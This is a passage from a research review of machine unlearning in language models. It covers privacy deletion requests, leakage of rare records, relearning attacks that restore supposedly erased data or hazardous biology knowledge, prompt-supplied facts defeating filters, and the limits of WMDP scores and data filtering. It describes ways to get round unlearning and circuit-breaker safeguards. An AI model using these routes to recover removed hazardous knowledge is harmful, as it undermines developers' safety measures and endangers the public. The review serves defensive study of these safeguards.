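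The draft also restates the rule that a developer with no need to identify the people in its training data doesn't have to do so just to honour their rights. The right to erasure then applies only if the person supplies information that identifies them. An obscure person who wants a phone number removed may therefore have to provide the number or the address of a page that shows it. This gives the developer a very short forget set, which may miss copies the person doesn't know about.

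Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects to the draft's comparison with search engines. The EU's highest court gave search engines some leeway with sensitive data. The commentary attributes this leeway to their ability to remove a result for one person, on request and in a way that others can verify, and trained models have no comparable ability.

### Records with unusual details

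In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning gives less protection to people with unusual records.

One study used emails that a US regulator had released from Enron, a failed American energy company. Many of the emails contain phone numbers, whose first three digits indicate a region. Houston's code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the collection, while 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, appears once.

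The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and Llama-2-7B on 50,000, with five passes through the data, then unlearned 1 per cent of them. They compared three kinds of forget set:

- emails with phone numbers, chosen at random
- canaries, which were the same emails with the area code changed to the rarest one
- real emails with the rarest area codes

A canary differs from the original email only in its area code, so any difference in the results must come from that code. The researchers repeated the test with rare email domains and with the years of European court judgments.

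They measured leakage with membership inference, comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set:

leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A score of zero means an attacker learns no more from the unlearned model than from the retrained one. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, a score of 0.19 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.6 for the unlearned model. The table gives the scores for GPT-2 and phone numbers under the simplest attack, which uses only the model's loss on each email. SCRUB trains a model so that its predictions move away from the original ones on the forget set and stay close to them on the remaining data. Langevin unlearning adds random noise during the original training and during a short further training run on retained data.

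| Method | Random emails | Canaries | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

Unusual records leaked at least 20 per cent more than random ones in most cases across seven unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two models. Wei, Li and colleagues conclude that choosing a forget set at random, as is usual, underestimates the risk to minorities, by which they mean any group whose data is uncommon in the training set.

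However, the unusual records already leaked more before unlearning. Gradient ascent removed 53 per cent of the leakage for random emails, 51 per cent for canaries and 63 per cent for real emails with rare codes. In this case, the unusual records were about as easy to unlearn as the others, but they still leaked more afterwards.

In some of the Llama-2 results, however, random emails were more exposed than canaries. After gradient ascent, the score was −0.562 for random emails and −0.430 for canaries. A negative score means that unlearning went too far, which also exposes the deleted emails. Some of the largest percentages also come from tiny starting values. One reported increase of 1,400 per cent is a change from −0.005 to 0.065.

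The way the score is calculated can also enlarge the gap. For emails with rare domains, GPT-2 scored as high as 1.468 before unlearning. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the retrained model's AUC must have been 0.405 or lower. These emails looked less familiar than ordinary ones to a model that had never seen them, and dividing by that low figure raises the score. The canaries have a different problem. They all share one area code, so GPT-2 may have learned that the code was common in the collection, which would not happen with one person who has a rare code. All 100 canaries would then look familiar even if GPT-2 had memorized none of them individually.

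The study is consistent with the evidence that rare facts are easier to erase on average. Krishnan and colleagues compared facts with different numbers of mentions, while a canary and its original have the same number of copies and differ only in content. Fewer copies leave a weaker trace, but for the same number of copies, unusual content can leave a stronger trace than ordinary content because the model can't predict it from other data. A phone number from Allentown that appears on two web pages has both few copies and unusual content, and neither study measured which matters more.

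Averages also hide the people at greatest risk. If three people in a hundred have unusual records that leak twice as much as everyone else's, average leakage rises by only 3 per cent. Wei, Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst result from the three kinds of forget set. That result is still an average over a group, so it could miss one person whose record remains exposed.

### Damage to similar biographies

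The Enron models were fine-tuned on emails, but Hubble's models were pretrained on data that included invented biographies. Wei and colleagues tried to remove half of the biographies that each appeared 256 times in that data, and measured the damage to the half the model was supposed to keep.

Besides RMU, the researchers used representation rerouting, which pushes hidden states for the forget set away from their original directions, and SatImp, which gives different tokens in the forget set different weights in the loss. To measure the result, they gave the model the beginning of a biography and had it choose the next detail from a list. The ideal model would do no better on the deleted biographies than the standard Hubble model, which had never seen them, but would do as well as before on everything else.

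No method reached that target at any setting the researchers tried. All three moved the model towards the standard one on the deleted biographies, but accuracy also fell on the biographies it was supposed to keep and on others that had never been in the training data. SatImp came closest to the target. These tests used Wikipedia text as the retain set. When the researchers instead used the biographies the model was meant to keep, the general pattern was the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

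The target may be slightly too strict. A model retrained on everything except the deleted half would still learn the common format from the other biographies, and Hubble's models assigned higher probability even to unseen biographies after training on similar ones. The retrained model might score a little higher on the deleted half than the standard model does. But this can't explain the damage to the biographies that were supposed to stay.

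Whether that damage matters depends on whose details the model loses. Few people would object if deleting one private phone number made the model worse at reciting others. But a request from a minor author could make the model less accurate about other minor authors, who may want it to know their work. Membership inference can barely detect a biography that appears only once in the training data, so there would be little removal to observe.

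### Side effects and recovery

Chen, Wang and colleagues (*PrivUn*, 2026) studied such side effects in more detail. They extracted names and personal details, such as email addresses, from the Enron emails and turned them into questions of the form "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]". They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on this material and on news articles, then compared 19 unlearning methods. In one version of the experiment, they supplied only a fifth of the records for unlearning, because a developer rarely has a complete list of the private data in a model.

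The table shows the percentage of details on that list that each model revealed. For the original and retrained models, the figures cover all the private records instead. The second column gives results for prompts that included a few example answers, and the last gives results for models after further training on 50 samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer a substitute answer, such as a refusal, over the original one.

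| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Retrained without private data | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

Gradient ascent and NPO look almost perfect when tested with direct questions, but relearning brings most of the details back. The retrained model scored 13.1 per cent, which is how much a model can guess or newly learn from the 50 samples. After relearning, the NPO model had about 92 per cent of the original model's advantage over the retrained one. The figure for gradient ascent is less certain because its relearning took ten passes through the samples, while the retrained model had only three. RMU resisted recovery best, but its score on questions about the news articles fell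 from 27.4 to 8.4.

Chen and colleagues call this "shallow forgetting" and cite gaps of more than 50 percentage points between direct questions and relearning for 15 of the 19 methods. Those gaps overstate the effect of unlearning, since the original model already had a 46-point gap. Their comparison of hidden states is stronger evidence. NPO left the hidden states almost unchanged until layer 24 of 28, which suggests that it mostly altered how the model turns its knowledge into an answer.

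Unlearning affected the details it had not targeted almost as much as the listed ones it had. With one variant of gradient ascent, relearning restored 53.1 per cent of the listed details and 53.3 per cent of the unlisted ones. Direct questions also drew almost nothing about either group. How closely people were connected in the network of senders and recipients did not predict which details the model forgot (the correlation was −0.05). One well-connected person's address became roughly 40 times more probable after unlearning.

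The similarity between two records' gradients was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. A record's gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the model's loss on it most quickly. If gradient ascent takes a small step of size η to unlearn record *i*, the loss on record *j* changes by approximately

η × (gradient for *i*) · (gradient for *j*)

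The dot product is large when the same change to the parameters affects both records, so the correlation is unsurprising. In practice, someone's deletion request may affect people who have no visible connection with that person. The shared question format could account for some of the similarity, since suppressing the standard wording of an answer, as in Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment, would affect everyone in the Enron set.

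Chen and colleagues tried to make forgetting deeper by training the later layers to reproduce the hidden states the model had before fine-tuning. This reduced recovery to about 34 per cent for listed details and 30 per cent for unlisted ones, without damaging the model's answers to the news questions the way RMU did. But the method requires an earlier model that never saw the private data, and no such model exists for a phone number learned in pretraining.

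### Deletions that expose other people

Even perfect deletion can make someone else's data easier to extract. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They used membership inference to find the 5,000 most exposed of 50,000 training pictures, removed them and retrained the classifiers from scratch.

The attack originally identified 1.5 per cent of the training pictures, at a setting where it wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 pictures from outside the training data. Among the 45,000 less exposed pictures, it identified only 0.1 per cent. That figure rose to 0.6 per cent after the more exposed pictures were removed, because some pictures that had been safe became outliers. Removing 5,000 pictures at random had no such effect.

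The effect was also local. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy on another picture from 66 to 81 per cent. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could request the deletion of particular records to expose somebody else's. They also point out that a developer who ignores a deletion request because the record seems safe today may find it exposed once other people's records are deleted.

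Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded every inserted address it produced. After deleting those addresses from the data, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again and repeated the prompts. The new model did not produce the deleted addresses, but it produced others that had not appeared before. After four rounds of deletion, the prompts no longer produced any inserted addresses.

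Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, which random deletion did not do in the image experiment. Chance differences between training runs don't fully explain this, because models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than models retrained on the unchanged data. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses relatively high probability, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

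In a separate experiment, Borkar and colleagues found that adding other people's addresses usually made existing ones easier to extract too. Both adding and removing data can change who is at risk, and a developer can't tell who without testing again.

Each address occurred only once, but the Wikipedia text contained only about two million tokens, so that is as frequent as 5,000 occurrences in ten billion. The addresses were therefore not rare in the way that a phone number on two web pages is. The researchers also tested full retraining, not approximate unlearning, and leave open whether the effect occurs with methods such as NPO.

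### Alternatives to unlearning

For a model already in use, the main alternative is an output filter, which checks replies and blocks any that contain a person's details. According to *Thought for the week* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EDPB expects developers to use filters as one of several safeguards for sensitive data. REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* reports that the draft guidelines also mention unlearning. A filter suits a single request well because it takes effect at once, leaves the model's other knowledge intact, and works equally well whether a number appeared in the training data twice or a thousand times.

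Privacy World objects that a filter only hides the data, which remains in the model's parameters. A filter therefore does little for someone who objects to the use of their data rather than its disclosure. It offers no protection once a developer publishes the parameters, because anyone can then run the model without it. The operator also needs to keep some record of a person's details so that the filter can recognise them.

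Other measures have to come before training. Removing duplicates still leaves one copy of a number that appeared twice, and it does nothing to protect the addresses in Borkar and colleagues' work. Wei and colleagues suggest combining it with diluting the sensitive text in a larger training set and placing that text early in training. A developer who can identify the sensitive text could also leave it out. The EDPB recommends this for details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers. A filter for such formats might catch the number on the two web pages, but it would miss a medical detail in an ordinary sentence.

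Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, usually by capping each record's influence on an update and adding random noise. The guarantee has the same form as the formal definition of approximate unlearning, but here the factor e^ε limits the effect of adding or removing one record. A model trained this way already resembles one trained without the record, so a deletion request may require no further change.

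Differential privacy gives its strongest guarantee for rare data. If a record appears *k* times, removing every copy can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 1, that limit is about 2.7 for one copy and 7.4 for two. For a famous text with a thousand copies, it is too high to be useful. A test on Harry Potter would therefore make differential privacy look useless even if it protected a rare phone number well.

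The main drawback of strong guarantees is that they usually make models less accurate. Carlini and colleagues note this and cite Feldman's argument about memorizing single examples as an explanation. Weaker noise reduces accuracy less but gives a weaker guarantee. In the Enron phone-number test, most of the benefit of Langevin unlearning came from noise added during training. This noise cut leakage from 0.190 to 0.097 for random emails and from 0.340 to 0.170 for emails with rare codes. The unlearning step then lowered these scores only to 0.092 and 0.157. The noise was too weak to give a useful formal guarantee, and emails with rare codes still leaked far more than random ones.

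How well differential privacy protects a person also depends on what the developer counts as one record. If each web page is a record, someone whose number appears on fifty pages has much weaker protection than someone whose number appears on two.

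## Removing hazardous knowledge

A deletion request concerns one person's records, but a developer who wants a safer model usually tries to remove knowledge of a whole subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses or methods of breaking into computers. Some of that knowledge appears in standard textbooks, and some may come from a single document.

### How common hazardous knowledge is

Schools and universities teach much of the science needed for a weapon. This science appears in a great many training documents and nearly all of its uses are harmless, so removing it from a model would be too broad a remedy, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues for school chemistry. Other hazardous knowledge consists of specific details that may appear in only a few specialist documents, such as an unexpected experimental result, a laboratory technique or a little-known software flaw.

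The best available counts come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a test of filtering that searched about 410 million web documents for biology that might help someone create a biological threat. A list of technical terms flagged about 35 million documents, or 8.42 per cent. Of these, a classifier rated about 3.9 million, or 0.94 per cent of all the documents, as more likely hazardous than not.

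These figures are too high, because the filters also catch harmless text. One version removed, for example, a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code. But even if nine in ten of the 3.9 million documents were false alarms, almost 400,000 would remain, so the subject as a whole is not rare.

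A detail about a hazardous topic may be rare even when the topic is common. Thousands of pages can mention a virus when only one explains how a laboratory overcame a certain difficulty with it. O'Brien and colleagues don't report how many documents contain the answer to each WMDP question, but their main source of web text is public, so someone could count them, much as Krishnan and colleagues counted mentions of capitals and authors. Without those counts, nobody can tell whether unlearning works as well on the rare answers in WMDP as on the common ones.

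### What a WMDP score measures

WMDP leaves out details that its makers considered too sensitive to publish. These probably include some of the rarest details, which the test can therefore cover only indirectly.

A model can also answer many of the questions without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the 1,273 biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They also showed three language models the four options without the question. Each model picked the right option at least half the time, and all three were right on 405 questions. Three independent random guesses would all be right on about 20.

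They dealt with this in two ways. One was to drop the 405 questions, which left 868. The other was to hide the options and compare the probabilities that a model gives to each answer on its own, which works for 1,076 of the questions. Hiding the options makes the test much harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72 per cent on the full set and 46 per cent with the options hidden. Dropping the 405 questions may go slightly too far, since a model sometimes needs real knowledge to recognise the right option as the only true statement.

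A score near 25 per cent shows that a model can no longer choose the right answers to most of these questions in this format. It reveals little about any one of them. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

With 1,273 questions, the standard error at chance is about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 27.4 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing. A model could get that score while still knowing about 40 of the answers, and the score would not show whether one of them was a rare and dangerous detail. Feng and colleagues also found that a method can look effective on multiple-choice questions but fail when the model has to write out the answer.

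WMDP also does not test whether a model can help someone carry out a task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such help may require interpreting images or using software tools, while the questions cover only facts. A model that fails the questions could still be useful to an attacker who supplied the facts, and passing them does not mean a model would be of practical help.

### Keeping the knowledge out of training

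Deep Ignorance avoids having to remove hazardous knowledge from a model by filtering the training data first. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture that included scientific papers, encyclopedia entries and practice questions.

To build the filter, the researchers had a large language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had classed as hazardous. A second round of checks left 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. In the milder version, flagged documents go on to the classifier, which was trained on 198,184 examples. Some of these were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or news articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same content in other forms. Even when the researchers used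 both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. The first column of scores covers the 868 harder-to-guess questions, and the last averages four general tests.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
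| Term list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with classifier added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, and their general scores barely dropped. The apparent gain in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is probably not a benefit of filtering.

With the options shown, though, the filtered models stayed about ten points above chance. They may have used general biology, clues in the wording or the few relevant documents that the filter missed. A failed experiment in the same study suggests that clues in the wording helped. The researchers used a language model to rewrite hazardous papers with false information, then added these to the training data of filtered models. They expected scores to fall further, but they rose on several tests. The false information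 couldn't have taught the models the correct answers, so the researchers suspect that familiarity with the vocabulary helped them guess.

### A reference model for unlearning

Studies of pretrained knowledge usually lack a reference model retrained without the targeted text, but a filtered model comes close to one. It has the same design as the unfiltered model and was trained on the same number of tokens, but its training data contained almost none of that text. Hubble provides such model pairs for inserted passages, and Deep Ignorance provides them for knowledge that developers want to remove.

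The two filtered models scored 39.9 and 41.2 per cent on all 1,273 biology questions, including the easily guessed ones, so a good score for an unlearned model is around 40 per cent rather than 25. In the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, RMU and NPO brought Zephyr-7B down to about 30 per cent. The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a different model, but it started from a higher score, and a version of it without this knowledge should guess at least as well as the filtered models. A score of 30 per cent therefore looks more like that of a model whose answers unlearning has disrupted than that of one that never learned the subject.

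The reference model lacks more than the hazardous material, because the filter also removed so much harmless text. It may also have seen some hazardous documents. In tests, the term list caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, but that figure is probably too high for the web as a whole. The test collection consisted of scientific papers, rewritten versions of them and web pages that the list had already flagged, so the tests could not show how often the list misses web pages that describe a technique in everyday language and use fewer than two of the listed terms.

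Suppose the filter does remove 98 per cent of hazardous pages and misses the rest at random. About 20 copies of a fact that appears on 1,000 pages would survive, so the model would see it far less often than before. A detail that appears on only one page would have a 2 per cent chance of surviving intact and would otherwise disappear completely. About 200 of 10,000 such details would survive, and an average score would not show which. Hubble's results suggest that a large model would memorise few of these well enough to recite them. But the misses are unlikely to be random, because a detail in an unusual kind of document is both rarer and harder for a filter to recognise.

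### Fine-tuning and search

To test how well filtering holds up, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's hazardous biology collection for two passes, a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They ran the same attack on unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, which works like the representation rerouting tested on Hubble's models. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the methods that developers apply after training.

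Most of the relearning attacks on WMDP used a handful of samples, but this one used 24,453 papers, including those behind the test questions. It can therefore teach the answers, and it measures how much training that takes. A second experiment is better evidence of whether the models still held hazardous knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change because they had no such knowledge to recover.

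The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since experts would have to find and select it. This obstacle is different for a single rare detail, because an attacker who has the document needed to teach it to a model already has the detail.

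Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers and had a language model write a difficult question about each. When the relevant abstract came with the question, the filtered models did well, because they could read and use facts they had not learned. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, as did models that combined circuit breaking with filtering. No combination of defenses worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

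A model with a search tool could find such an abstract even if the web held only one copy, so the rarity of a detail in training then offers little protection. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same tool could also find the document directly, so the model might contribute little, though it could still help a novice understand it.

### Finer filters and other ways of training

Filtering out a whole document wastes harmless text when only one sentence is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, noting that GPT-2 had learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless substitute while preserving knowledge of biology.

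One version of the method leaves medical words visible but does not train the model to predict them. A stricter version replaces them with a placeholder. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the stricter version. It needed about one thirtieth to match a model trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

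Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one. Strict token filtering required 13 times as much text as RMU, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as much. That 1.5-fold advantage looks much weaker than the tenfold one document filtering had in Deep Ignorance. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures, but the choice of filter may also explain part of the gap. O'Brien's team removed anything doubtful, while Rathi and Radford set their filters to balance missed text against false alarms.

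Other results in the paper support that explanation. When the researchers added mistakes to the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for some errors but removed more harmless text. The researchers also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Their measurements can't show whether this happens with rare details, because a drug mentioned in one missed sentence would barely affect a model's average performance on medical text.

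*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to remove a subject from a model even when filters miss some of the text about it. During training, the method directs what the model learns from labelled documents into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer later sets to zero. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. It also removed more when some labels were wrong. This may be because the model also uses the reserved parameters when it trains on an unlabelled biology article, so much of what it learns from the article is stored there. In larger models, less knowledge leaked into the other parameters. The method could help with a single hazardous document that no filter recognised, although the test removed a broad subject rather than an isolated fact.

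Gradient ascent may also work better during training than after it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps of gradient ascent meant to suppress knowledge of medicine, again a whole field. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

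It is hard to tell how much developers filter their training data for hazards. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned such filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data before training, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

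Some researchers would keep the knowledge in the model and control access to it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training a model to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker precedes its reply. The operator's software adds the marker for approved users, such as biologists who need the information for legitimate work. A user who types the marker into a prompt still gets a refusal. But the knowledge stays in the parameters, so the method offers little protection against someone who has a copy of the model and can insert the marker.

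### Rebuilding an ability from harmless knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* favours unlearning over refusal training as a safeguard. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) accepts that unlearning can contribute to safety but doubts that it can control what a model is able to do.

Barez and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between knowledge and capability. A fact can come from identifiable documents, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A developer who removes methods of attacking software from a model will still want it to program well and understand how networks work. The model may be able to use that remaining knowledge to work out an attack that was not in the forget set. The same could happen with a chemical process, and they add that the new route might be harder to detect than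 the old one. Adding the harmless knowledge to the forget set would destroy much of the model's value.

They also say that removing hazardous knowledge can make a model less safe. A model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect them in code it writes or reviews. The same explanation of a flaw can help both a defender and an attacker, so whether it is harmful depends on who asks.

Barez and colleagues argue for these possibilities without testing them. Deep Ignorance provides some evidence against them. The filtered models kept their general knowledge but did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when the answer options were hidden. At that size, they evidently did not reconstruct the missing facts. However, the test compared the probabilities of four ready-made answers and did not let the models reason in steps. A much more capable model that could reason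 in steps would be a harder case. The results with abstracts in the prompt also fit the distinction between knowledge and capability, because the models lacked the facts but could use them once the prompt supplied them.

How serious the objection is depends on whether the model can derive the missing detail from other knowledge. A model can derive a consequence of standard chemistry even if no training document states it. It can't derive a phone number or the outcome of an experiment that theory doesn't predict. Removing a rare detail that the model can't derive could create a real obstacle, while removing one it can derive might only make it do some extra reasoning. Counting the documents that contain a detail wouldn't show which kind it is, since both kinds may appear only once.

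This is also why Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning. Private data is specific, and a model can't work it out from general knowledge. For hazards, Shankar and colleagues require the unlearned model to be equivalent to one that never had the data. A capable model might meet even that standard and still work out some of what its developer wanted to exclude.

Tests on the Harry Potter novels help show whether a method can remove stored content. If training on a few related passages brings the characters' names back, that is a reason to distrust the method with hazardous facts too. But nobody can deduce the novels' plot from a general knowledge of English, so even perfect removal would not answer Barez and colleagues' objection that a model may work out removed facts from what it still knows. Testing this would require removing something derivable, such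 as a set of harmless results in chemistry, and then giving the model time to work them out again.
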